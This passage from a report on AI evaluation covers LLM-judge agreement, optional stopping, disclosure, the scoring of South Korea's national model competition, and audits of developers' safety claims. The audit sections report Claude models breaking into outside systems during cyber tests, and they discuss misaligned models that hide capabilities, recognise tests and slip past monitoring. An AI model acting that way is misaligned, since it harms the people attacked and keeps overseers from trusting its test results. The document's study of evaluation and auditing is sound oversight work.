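The judge and the people agree on 180 answers, or 90 per cent, but chance alone would produce 69 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.69)/(1 − 0.69), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

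The direction of the errors matters more for the final score. People passed 78 per cent of the sample, so the judge's pass rate was 6 points too high. Prediction-powered inference, which the network suggests, combines the judge's marks on all 2,000 answers with the correction from the sample. It gives a score of 78 per cent, plus or minus about 4.5 points, compared with 5.7 points from the human marks alone. The reduction in the margin is modest here and would be larger with a more accurate judge.

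When comparing models, evaluators should check the judge's scores on a sample of each model's answers. If model B leads model A by 4 points, but the judge overscores B by 5 points relative to A, the lead is due to the judge's error. Such a bias could arise if one model writes longer answers, or if the judge gives higher scores to the style of models from its own developer.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google model marked the answers and an Anthropic model rechecked a sample of those marked wrong. The recheck flagged about 3 per cent of those marks as doubtful, which suggests that the judge rarely marked a correct answer wrong. Because the recheck covered only answers marked wrong, it could not show how often the judge accepted incorrect ones. Kelly and colleagues also had two model judges classify the causes of the failures, and the judges agreed on 84 per cent of cases (kappa 0.81). Two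 judges can make the same mistake, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with people would be.

### Deciding when to stop

Evaluators can waste money by repeating a test after the answer is clear. They can also mislead themselves by watching the scores and stopping as soon as a favoured model is ahead. If two models are equally good and a team checks for a significant difference five times at equal intervals, its chance of wrongly finding one rises from 5 to about 14 per cent.

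AISI's tool optstop avoids that problem by basing the decision to stop testing on how precise the estimate is, regardless of which model is ahead. Pilditch (2026) explains the procedure in *Knowing When to Stop*. After each batch of results, the software calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with a stated probability (97 per cent by default) if the statistical assumptions are right. If the target width is 5 points, testing stops once the estimate is precise to within 2.5 points either way. The software applies this rule to repeated runs of a single item and to groups of items.

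A second rule stops the test when the interval has almost stopped narrowing. The final interval may still be wide then, so evaluators should always publish it. An ordinary 97 per cent interval 5 points wide around a score of 80 per cent would need about 1,200 different items, far more than the ministry has.

Optstop requires a narrower interval when a model succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time, because a safety evaluator may be looking for a single rare success. It multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target requires an interval less than 1 point wide.

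Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 items and ten runs per item. It would have saved between 57 and 97 per cent of the planned runs, and between 59 and 84 per cent in the three settings with pass-or-fail scoring. Stopping early changed the scores by 0.6 points on average and by 2.2 points at most. A change as large as 2.2 points could reverse a decision about a model close to a threshold, though it would hardly matter in a general survey of models.

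The tool has other limits. In a simulation of pass-or-fail tests, its 94 per cent intervals contained the true value only about 80 per cent of the time. The tool also needs items to be in random order, but Inspect shuffles them only if the evaluator switches that option on. Testing may stop after different items for two models, which leaves fewer shared questions for a paired comparison.

AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests introducing the tool gradually. A team can first apply it to a finished evaluation, then run it in the background of a full test and record when it would have stopped the test. The team should let it stop live tests only if the early results match the full ones.

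### What to publish and what to withhold

Readers can rarely check a published score. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and found that 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as a prompt or generation setting. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5 per cent in about half the cases.

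The Canadian institute argues that evaluators should be as open as they safely can. At a minimum, they should publish:

- the purpose of the test and the uses it covers
- the method
- the exact system and its settings
- the uncertainty and limits of the results
- any conflict of interest

The institute gives practical as well as ethical reasons for openness. Other researchers can find mistakes in an open evaluation, and buyers can judge whether the test conditions resemble their own. The institute also accepts that the amount of detail reported should be proportionate to a system's risk and likely impact.

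The institute makes exceptions for dangerous test material, attack methods, and questions that developers could use for training. A set of questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one, and a list of successful jailbreaks could show people how to bypass a model's safeguards. The institute therefore distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and developers, who may need the full details to fix a fault.

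This policy, called selective disclosure, could become an excuse for hiding embarrassing results. Evaluators can reduce that danger by separating findings from methods. For example, they could publish that two testers got past a model's safeguards in six hours, but send the prompts only to the developer. Evaluators should state in the report what they left out, why, and who outside the team has seen it.

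Even when a test set is secret, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked the questions and provide harmless examples. The Canadian institute proposes withholding at least part of every benchmark, and says that contamination would fall substantially only if a large share were withheld. Researchers still disagree about how large that share should be. If evaluators withhold everything, a trusted reviewer should check the full set for faulty questions.

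Publishing item-level results without the questions is often a good compromise. A file that lists "item 1, model A right, model B wrong" lets anyone repeat the paired analysis without revealing the content of the items. Evaluators should also keep the full transcripts and the judge's records, even if they cannot release them.

### A one-page report

The template below covers the Canadian institute's minimum and adds the checks described in this section. The right-hand column contains an invented result for the Korean ministry. The International Network recommends preregistration, in which evaluators agree on the plan and a draft report before testing. The ministry would therefore fill in the first six rows before the final run, except the outcome of the check on the judge.

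| Heading | What to include | The ministry's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Who will use the result, and any threshold | Head of grants will start a six-month pilot if the score is at least 85 per cent |
| Ability | Definition and exclusions | Answering officers' questions about Korean proposals and citing the right page; excludes summaries, fairness and hostile text |
| System | Version, host, settings and tools | Compressed copy, with version number and date; ministry's servers; reasoning on; no web search |
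| Items | Number, source, language and exposure | 100 unpublished questions in Korean, written by officers from closed proposals |
| Procedure | Tuning, limits and number of runs | Prompt tuned on 40 other questions, then frozen; five runs per question |
| Scoring | Rule and check on the judge | Model judge, with version number; two officers marked 100 answers and agreed with it on 96, with errors evenly split |
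| Result | Score, interval and what the interval covers | 88 per cent; 95 per cent interval of 83 to 93 for similar questions |
| Reliability | Consistency and worst failures | Right all five times on 79 questions and never right on 6; twice described an ineligible applicant as eligible |
| Problems | Faults, reruns and changes of plan | A server fault affected 20 runs; team repeated all 20 |
| Withheld | What, why and who has seen it | Questions and proposals, to protect applicants and allow reuse; an outside statistician saw both |
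| Interests | Funding and links with the developer | Ministry paid for the test; no payments from the developer |
| Conclusion | The strongest claim the result supports | Model met the threshold for a pilot; accuracy on new proposals could be slightly below 85 per cent, so officers must check its answers |

Press officers and journalists often shorten the conclusion further, so evaluators can help by writing an accurate short version themselves. These examples use the two models and the 300 safety trials above.

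| Misleading headline | Correction |
|---|---|
| Model B beats model A by 84 per cent to 80 | Model B got 8 more of 200 questions right, too few to show which model is better. On similar questions, B could be up to 9 points ahead or 1 point behind. |
| AI model never gives dangerous advice, tests find | The model gave no dangerous advice in 300 trials. It could still do so in up to about 1 in 100 similar requests, and the trials did not include deliberate attacks. |

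## Ranking publicly funded models in a national competition

A funder that tests several models has benchmark scores, experts' marks and user ratings for each, and must combine them to decide whom to fund. The formula can change the result even if every score is accurate. South Korea's competition to build a national AI model is a good example because the government eventually published every team's second-round scores.

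South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched its Independent AI Foundation Model project in June 2025 to produce a domestic model with at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's best (Nam, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, 2026). The ministry gave several teams computing power, data and money, and planned to drop the weakest about every six months until two remained. *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen consortia applied and five won places, and puts the project's total budget at about $350 million.

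### The independence rule

In the first round, which ended in January 2026, teams could earn up to 40 points from benchmarks, 35 from experts and 25 from users. Digital Today reports that the ministry assigned 10 of the benchmark points to a test by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), 20 to a set of 13 well-known benchmarks, and 10 to a comparison with the foreign model that each team had set out to match. The NIA test covered mathematics, knowledge, long texts, reliability and safety, and the Korean AI Safety Institute helped with the last two. Ten outside experts read the teams' technical reports and training logs, and 49 AI specialists tried the models on websites built for the purpose.

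LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. NC AI came last and left the competition, as the rules required. Naver Cloud had enough points to continue, but the ministry removed it for using ready-made encoders from the Chinese company Alibaba. Encoders turn images and sound into a form the model can process. Under the ministry's independence rule, teams could borrow open-source designs but had to train the weights themselves from scratch.

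Independence was therefore a requirement that a high benchmark score could not offset. This made sense for a project meant to give Korea a model it could rebuild and run without foreign permission. The timing was harder to defend. Kan and colleagues report that the government decided what teams could take from open source only after the teams had submitted their models. Naver said it had its own encoders and could have swapped them in at any time, so a clearer rule might have kept it in the competition.

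The ministry filled the vacant place with Motif Technologies, a start-up with fewer than 30 staff. According to *독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여* (최, 2026), five of the eight judges who chose it had judged earlier stages of the project. Three of those five had sat on the January panel, which had helped create the vacancy.

### How the leader on the index came last

The second round kept the 40/35/25 split but changed how the points were awarded. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which a San Francisco company compiles from nine tests of agent work, coding, science and general knowledge, supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points. An expanded NIA test supplied the other 15. A panel of 185 members of the public joined 49 heads of AI start-ups in rating the models. Each team that advanced would get about 1,000 advanced graphics processors for six months, which would cost roughly 40 billion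 won to rent.

Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, gives the results from August.

| Part (points available) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA test (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| Start-up heads (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
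| Public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Motif led the outside index with 47, ahead of Upstage on 37, SK Telecom on 35 and LG on 31. But Motif came last in the other four parts, and the ministry eliminated it.

The index has a maximum of 100, so the ministry divided each score by four to get points out of 25. The four scores became 11.75, 9.25, 8.75 and 7.75, and Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to 4 points. *Second Round of Dokpamo* (Han and Kim, 2026) gives Motif both 11.75 and 11.9 points. The second figure comes from the unrounded index score of 47.4, which divided by four is 11.85 and rounds to 11.9.

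No competitor could have come close to 25 points. The world's best model at the time had an index score of 63, which would have earned 15.75 points, so the competitors were in practice competing within a narrow range in the middle of the scale.

The ministry could have stretched the index scores instead, so that the best team got 25 points and the worst got none:

points = 25 × (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

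For Upstage, this gives 25 × (37.4 − 31.0)/(47.4 − 31.0), or 9.8 points. A milder option gives the leader 25 points and everyone else points in proportion to their score, so Upstage gets 25 × 37.4/47.4, or 19.7. The table shows the totals each formula would have produced from the same results.

| Formula | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Team eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index divided by four (used) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | Motif |
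| Index as a share of the best score | 80.3 | 80.2 | 77.6 | 78.9 | LG |
| Index stretched from 0 to 25 | 67.9 | 70.3 | 61.2 | 78.9 | LG |
| All five parts stretched | 77.7 | 71.5 | 60.7 | 25.0 | Motif |

Stretching only the index would have put Motif first and LG last. Stretching all five parts would have left Motif last by a wide margin, because it came last in the other four. Treating all five parts as shares of the best score also leaves Motif last, by about 0.6 of a point. Motif's complaint about the conversion therefore holds only if the index should be converted differently from the other parts.

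A funder might reasonably treat the index that way, since the project aimed to catch up with the world's best models. It could do so openly by raising the index's weight. If the other parts had shrunk in proportion, Motif would have overtaken LG once the index was worth about 37 of 100 points.

### Stated weights and actual gaps

A part of the competition affects the ranking only to the extent that the teams' scores on it differ. If the experts had given all four teams 29 points, their scores would not have affected the ranking, despite their 35 per cent weight.

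| Part | Stated weight | Gap between first and fourth | Share of the three gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 4.0 | 35% |
| Experts | 35 | 2.4 | 21% |
| Users | 25 | 5.0 | 44% |

The users' scores had the smallest weight, but they were the only part of the evaluation that changed which team came last. Without their 25 points, Upstage would have had 51.8, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, and LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. Motif would still have come last without the benchmarks or the experts' marks. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters that no single part had been decisive, according to *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"* (안, 2026), but this is inconsistent with the ministry's own figures. He was right that the public panel did not decide the result by itself, since Motif would also have come last without the panel's 10 points.

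Both panels rated the models from 1 to 5. The start-up heads gave Motif an average of 2.8 and the other teams between 3.6 and 3.9, and the public's averages were similar. Gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the panels knew which company had made each model, and adding more raters cannot remove a bias they all share. If both panels had rated Motif about two-thirds of a point higher, it would have overtaken LG.

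Upstage's ratings are some evidence that fame does not explain the result. Upstage is also a start-up, but its ratings were close to those of the two conglomerates' models. However, its link with the web portal Daum may have made it more familiar. Another possible cause is the websites, which the teams supplied themselves, since a clumsy page could lower a good model's ratings. Park Seung-hee, a vice-president of a Korean data company, raised this problem in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (서, 2026) and proposed recording which model version and system the users had tried.

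### The ministry's defence and the objections

The ministry said the project was meant to produce models people would use, as well as models that performed well in tests. For this reason, it had raised the usability part of the experts' marks from 10 points to 15. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the ministry also said the teams had agreed to the criteria beforehand. Rival companies also said that Motif, which had taken part in the discussions, had agreed to the criteria beforehand.

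Kan and colleagues call Motif's last place "baffling", because a lead of 10 points on the index has almost always meant a large improvement in ability. They also object that the experts' criteria favour big companies. This is plausible, since 15 of the 35 points were for a team's wider impact and its plans to contribute to the economy, and a firm of 30 people can promise less than a telecoms operator. A government may well want to fund companies that can spread a technology, but those points describe the company and should appear separately from any judgement of its model.

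Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, defends the result in *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (2026). He points out that the index tests models only in English, which is a good reason not to choose a Korean national model by it alone. He also argues that the smaller gap after conversion properly corrects for uncertainty about what index points mean. This argument is weaker, because the ministry would have divided the index by four even if it were perfectly reliable. Lee criticizes the experts' part, because ten people's opinions determined 35 points and nobody could repeat the exercise to check it. He would rather measure usability as the success rate on a fixed set of tasks.

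Motif's index score has also come under suspicion. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, announced that it had been the "sole data partner" for Motif's model and highlighted results on two of the nine tests in the index. Motif's chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, replied in *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업"* (서, 2026) that the data covered many kinds of agent work and had improved the model generally. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The Asia Business Daily (2026) reported that Artificial Analysis found no evidence of systematic memorisation or overfitting, and the ministry left the score unchanged.

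That check was limited because Artificial Analysis could examine the model's answers but not its training, an objection people in the industry raised in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (서, 2026). New private tasks of the same kinds would have been a better test.

The ministry made the dispute worse by releasing the results in stages. On 18 August it gave only averages and gaps. Two days later it named the leader in each part, and on 27 August it published the full scores, after Motif had asked for them and the other teams had agreed. The ministry had wanted to avoid stigmatising low-scoring companies, according to Money Today's *Government, after controversy over 'blind evaluation' of Independent AI Foundation Models* (2026). On 10 September the agency that runs the competition dismissed Motif's formal objection. Its letter reportedly gave no reasons, though the ministry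 promised to give them separately (김, 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*).

### How much safety counted

Teams could earn points for safety only in the NIA test. Kim lists eight areas in that test, including "safety" and "social safety". If all eight carried equal weight, these two were together worth 3.75 points out of 100. Money Today counts seven areas, only one of them for safety, which would be worth about 2.1 points if weighted equally. Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom but received fewer points, so the areas probably had unequal weights and the true figure may be different. Kim reports that LG did relatively well on safety but doesn't give any team's safety score.

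None of the other parts is likely to have added much. *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두(종합)* (서, 2026) lists the nine tests in the outside index, of which one checks for made-up facts and none checks for harmful answers. The experts' published criteria had no heading for safety. The experts also applied an ethical standard, but in January it concerned licences and the disclosure of sources. LG's own KGC-SAFETY test earned no points by itself.

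If all areas were weighted equally, SK Telecom or Upstage could have scored zero in both safety areas and still finished ahead of Motif. The ministry had already enforced a condition that no other strength could offset when it removed Naver in January over borrowed encoders. It set no such condition for safety, even though the teams were releasing model weights that nobody could recall.

### Since August

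None of the four models met the 95 per cent target, which would have required an index score above 57, according to Money Today's *Second round of the extended match... Concerns over falling behind global models*. In late August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, asked whether an evaluation system set up a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI trends changed every three to six months.

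In October the government announced a separate programme to build a frontier model, one that can compete with the most capable in the world. It plans to invest 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion), about ten times the older project's budget, and participating companies must match the money. The older project will concentrate more on industrial uses, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). Some experts doubt that the older project still has a purpose. In *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026), Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University says he expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model if it succeeds.

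LG, SK Telecom and Upstage have until the end of January 2027 to improve their models, and the ministry plans to choose two of the three by mid-February. In early November it was discussing with the teams whether to hide company and model names from the user panels (김, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토*). On 26 November the agency's officials said the framework would stay much the same, with deeper expert review and fairer user tests. They would not say whether the tests would be blind (이, 2026, *박윤규 NIPA 원장 "독파모 평가 지적사항 해소 방안 논의 중"*).

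Some users will work out which model they are using from its answers, as the ministry argued when it opposed blind tests, but imperfect blinding is still better than showing everyone the name. The agency could put all three models behind one plain website, instruct the models not to name their developer, and ask each user at the end to guess who made the model they had used. If the guesses were no better than chance, the blinding would have worked. If many were right, the agency could compare the ratings from users who guessed correctly with the rest. A shared website would also stop differences in page design from affecting the scores, though teams that compete on finished services would need a separate test.

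The project's new focus on industry is a reason to change the tests too. A manufacturer that wants a cheap, secure model for one task learns little from an index of general ability or ratings by members of the public.

### Publicly funded models elsewhere

Other governments fund models without making developers compete to stay in the programme. Japan's GENIAC programme supports many specialised projects through NEDO, a public research and development agency. One grant went to Asilla, which is building a model to interpret security-camera footage. Asilla plans to compare the model with existing ones on identifying abnormal events, understanding scenes, and accuracy at a trial site, and then to try it in real workplaces, according to NEDO's *独自映像データを活用した防犯ドメイン特化VLM基盤モデルの研究開発*. Asilla does the testing itself, and the results will mainly show whether the product is ready for customers. It is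 building on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, which Korea's independence rule would not have allowed.

Switzerland's Apertus had no domestic competitor. Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre built it and tested it on public benchmarks. They released it in September 2025 with its code and details of its training data, so outsiders can repeat much of the work. The EU-funded OpenEuroLLM project is a consortium of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres that build and evaluate models together.

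| Effort | Who tests | Main tests | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | Public agency, outside company, experts and users | General benchmarks, written plans, user ratings | The lowest team loses its support |
| Japan (Asilla) | The developer | Three measures specific to security footage | Trials with customers |
| Switzerland | The developers | Public benchmarks | Release, with material for outside checks |

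Korea's system produces the most independent evidence and the most disputes, because a company can lose its computing power over a difference of three points. Self-testing is cheaper and may be enough when no grant depends on the result, but a funder that relies on it cannot easily tell which of its projects gave good value. Running one small common test on every model it has funded would help it compare them.

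### Setting a scoring formula

A funder should publish the whole scoring formula before teams start training, including how raw scores are converted into points and an example with invented results. Publishing only "Benchmarks: 40 points" is not enough, as the four totals for Motif show. Korea revises its criteria every six months to keep up with the technology, which is sensible as long as each revision comes before the work it applies to.

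The funder should consult the teams about the weights but make the decision itself, because the teams have a stake in the outcome and future entrants can't be consulted. Two of the three remaining Korean teams have told reporters that they favour changes to the weights, and one of them wants benchmarks to count for less. A rival company cautioned, with good reason, that this would give more influence to the experts' marks, which are the least transparent part.

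Scoring against fixed reference points is usually better than stretching scores between the best and worst entrants. Suppose a fifth team had entered in August with an index score of 11. Stretching the scores would then have reduced Motif's overall lead over Upstage from 8.6 points to 0.3, although neither model had changed. The ministry could have avoided this by announcing in advance that an index score of 20 would earn no points and that 57, the level its target implied, would earn all 25.

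Before adopting a formula, the funder can try it on the previous round's scores or on invented ones. The funder should change each weight by a few points, use another reasonable conversion, and leave out one part at a time. If the same team comes last every time, the formula is robust enough. If the last-placed team changes, the funder should decide in advance how to handle a close result, for example by running more tests or keeping both teams for another round. It should also decide this for cases where the gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the totals.

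Points suit qualities that a funder is willing to trade against each other, such as speed and accuracy. A threshold is better where a shortfall in safety would be unacceptable. The Korean agency could require each model to stay below a set rate of harmful answers in Korean, and could have an outside body test the model's dangerous capabilities with its refusals removed. A team whose model failed would get no points for anything else until it fixed the problem.

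Under a threshold of 5 per cent harmful answers, a model with 4.9 per cent would pass and one with 5.1 per cent would fail, though the two may be equally safe. The rule should therefore state whether the measured rate or the upper end of its confidence interval has to meet the limit. It should also allow one repair and a retest on new questions within a fixed period, perhaps four weeks, and prohibit release of the weights until the model passes.

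## Auditing a developer's own safety claims

A funder can itself measure how often a model gives harmful answers, but would find it much harder to check a developer's claim that staff would notice a misbehaving agent, or that the risk of a catastrophe is low. Checking such claims takes an audit, because they rest on internal tests, surveys, logs and argument, most of which outsiders never see, and no single new test would settle them.

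An audit judges whether the evidence supports a claim about a model, whereas a test measures the model itself. An auditor can therefore believe a claim and still find it unproven. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and would probably have disagreed on that evidence alone. Other evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public report that the model had automated an important field.

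Anthropic based part of its case on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. A buyer who heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know about these problems. Auditors should therefore report separately whether they believe the claim and whether the developer has shown it to be true.

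### From a claim to a verdict

LG, for example, announced a score of 97.83 for K-EXAONE on its own Korean safety test, KGC-SAFETY, while its technical report gives 96.1. Suppose a Korean agency gives an auditor four weeks to check the claim.

The auditor first needs a version of the claim that could turn out to be false. "K-EXAONE is safe" is too vague, but "The released version of K-EXAONE, with reasoning on, answers 96.1 per cent of the 2,260 items safely, as scored by LG's model judge" is precise enough. The auditor also decides at this point what evidence will be adequate. A narrow claim is easier to support but less useful to a buyer, so the audit report should also compare the narrow claim with the company's advertising.

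The auditor next lists the evidence for each part of the claim. For LG, this would include the questions, the judge's instructions, the transcripts and a record of which versions the company tested. If any of this evidence is missing, readers have to trust the company on that part of the claim.

The auditor then reruns a sample. KGC-SAFETY has ten items for each of 226 risk areas, so the auditor could draw one at random from each. If the 96.1 per cent figure is right, about 217 of the 226 answers should be safe, and chance would rarely move the result by more than 2.5 points. If only 205 were safe (90.7 per cent), the auditor would know that the version, the settings or the marking had changed. LG should not choose the sample, because it could easily pick 226 safe answers from the 2,260.

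An auditor can use logs to check whether the test settings match the developer's claim. K-EXAONE scored 88.4 with reasoning off, so the reasoning setting matters a great deal. Logs can also reveal discarded runs, but only if the auditor samples from a complete list of runs, such as billing records, because the saved results omit the discarded ones. If LG had dropped 5 per cent of its runs, a random sample of 60 entries from the billing records would include at least one dropped run about 95 per cent of the time.

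A developer looking for safety problems can overlook relevant logs, and preparing for an outside review can expose the gap. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cyber tests, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the scan had missed some transcripts in which the model had internet access. The company noticed them in August while assembling material for METR's outside review, and they contained a fourth incident. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

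Interviews help explain what the documents leave out. The auditor should speak separately to the person who ran the test and the person who wrote the claim, and ask each of them which tests the team abandoned and who could have delayed the release. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on staff interviews, internal documents and written answers. Written answers are easier to check later, but interviewees have less time to word their answers carefully.

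The auditor also has to look for evidence that nobody offered, and can start by asking what evidence would exist if the claim were false. If K-EXAONE were unsafe in ways that LG's test does not cover, it would probably do badly on another organisation's test, and it scored only 60.9 on Scale AI's.

Finally, the auditor states how confident they are in each part of the claim. Here, they could be highly confident that LG reported its score accurately but have little confidence that the model is safe for the Korean public.

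### Standards for the evidence

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives auditors three standards for a developer's tests: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is correct for the test as the developer ran it. LG's score of 97.83 would lack internal validity if the judge misread Korean answers. Its external validity is doubtful if LG trained its model on the 226 risk areas and users ask about others. A result is reproducible if another team can obtain it with the same materials, which it can't do if nobody can say which version LG tested.

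The code is less helpful on what an auditor should be able to see. Its standard is "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these three descriptions to their own three levels of access, but their interpretation does not bind the Commission.

The code also has no scale for the auditor's confidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table compares the lower two.

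| | AAL-1, limited assurance | AAL-2, moderate assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Typically a few weeks | Months at least |
| Subject | One AI system | One or more systems and the company's wider practices |
| Access to models | Several versions and settings, through the developer's service | Some access to the model's internals, and the ability to remove all safeguards |
| Other evidence | A limited amount of private information about the system and related decisions | Unredacted safety cases, samples of logs, computing records, some training data, past incidents and interviews with staff |

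The highest level involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The computing records at AAL-2 help in a similar way, because auditors can use them to find test runs that the company left out of its report.

An assurance level describes how thoroughly the auditor investigated, not how safe the company is. A developer could get a damning report at AAL-2 after a clean one at AAL-1. A ministry that requires only "an AAL-2 audit" from its suppliers has therefore specified how thorough the audit must be, but not the result a supplier must achieve.

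### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's case for the safety of its models as of July 2026 shows how complicated a safety claim can be. The first part of its *Risk Report* (2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low, and divides its argument into eight claims. It argues, among other things, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases.

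An auditor has to check whether each claim is plausible and how the claims fit together. Anthropic gives four arguments that unnoticed misalignment is unlikely, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and its tests of their behaviour. From each argument alone, it concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but from all four together it concludes "very unlikely".

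Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and that each of four checks would miss such a model 30 per cent of the time but never raise a false alarm. If the checks fail independently and the model passes all four, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 0.1 per cent. If a misaligned model that passes one check always passes the others, the chance is still about 3 per cent. A model that recognises tests could be missed by several checks at once, and Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its argument that such recognition may be more common than it believes.

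METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report, relying solely on the report's internal version. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described their review as relatively lightweight. They did not rerun tests, so the review would fall short of even AAL-1. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

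Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If the risk is low mainly because capabilities are limited, the verdict may not hold for the next model, which needs a new assessment even if Anthropic changes nothing else.

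The reviewers were also not confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would probably have trusted the monitoring too much, with no way to discover the mistake.

### What readers could not check in November

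Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next assessment, of how far AI was speeding up research at the company. METR assigned the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, who spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

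METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate depends heavily on the method.

| Basis | Speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
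| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. But readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material was confidential and could help rival developers move faster. That is a reasonable motive, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. However, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot give a second opinion where one would be most useful.

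The assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's private and public statements. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company put its central estimate of the speedup just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two and how unsure the company was.

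The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

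A report can have few redactions and still not be open, because a company can leave evidence out from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report contained no redactions that the company had asked METR to comment on, but relied substantially on private evidence such as internal test suites and the staff survey. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep that evidence private.

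### Conflicts of interest and weak audits

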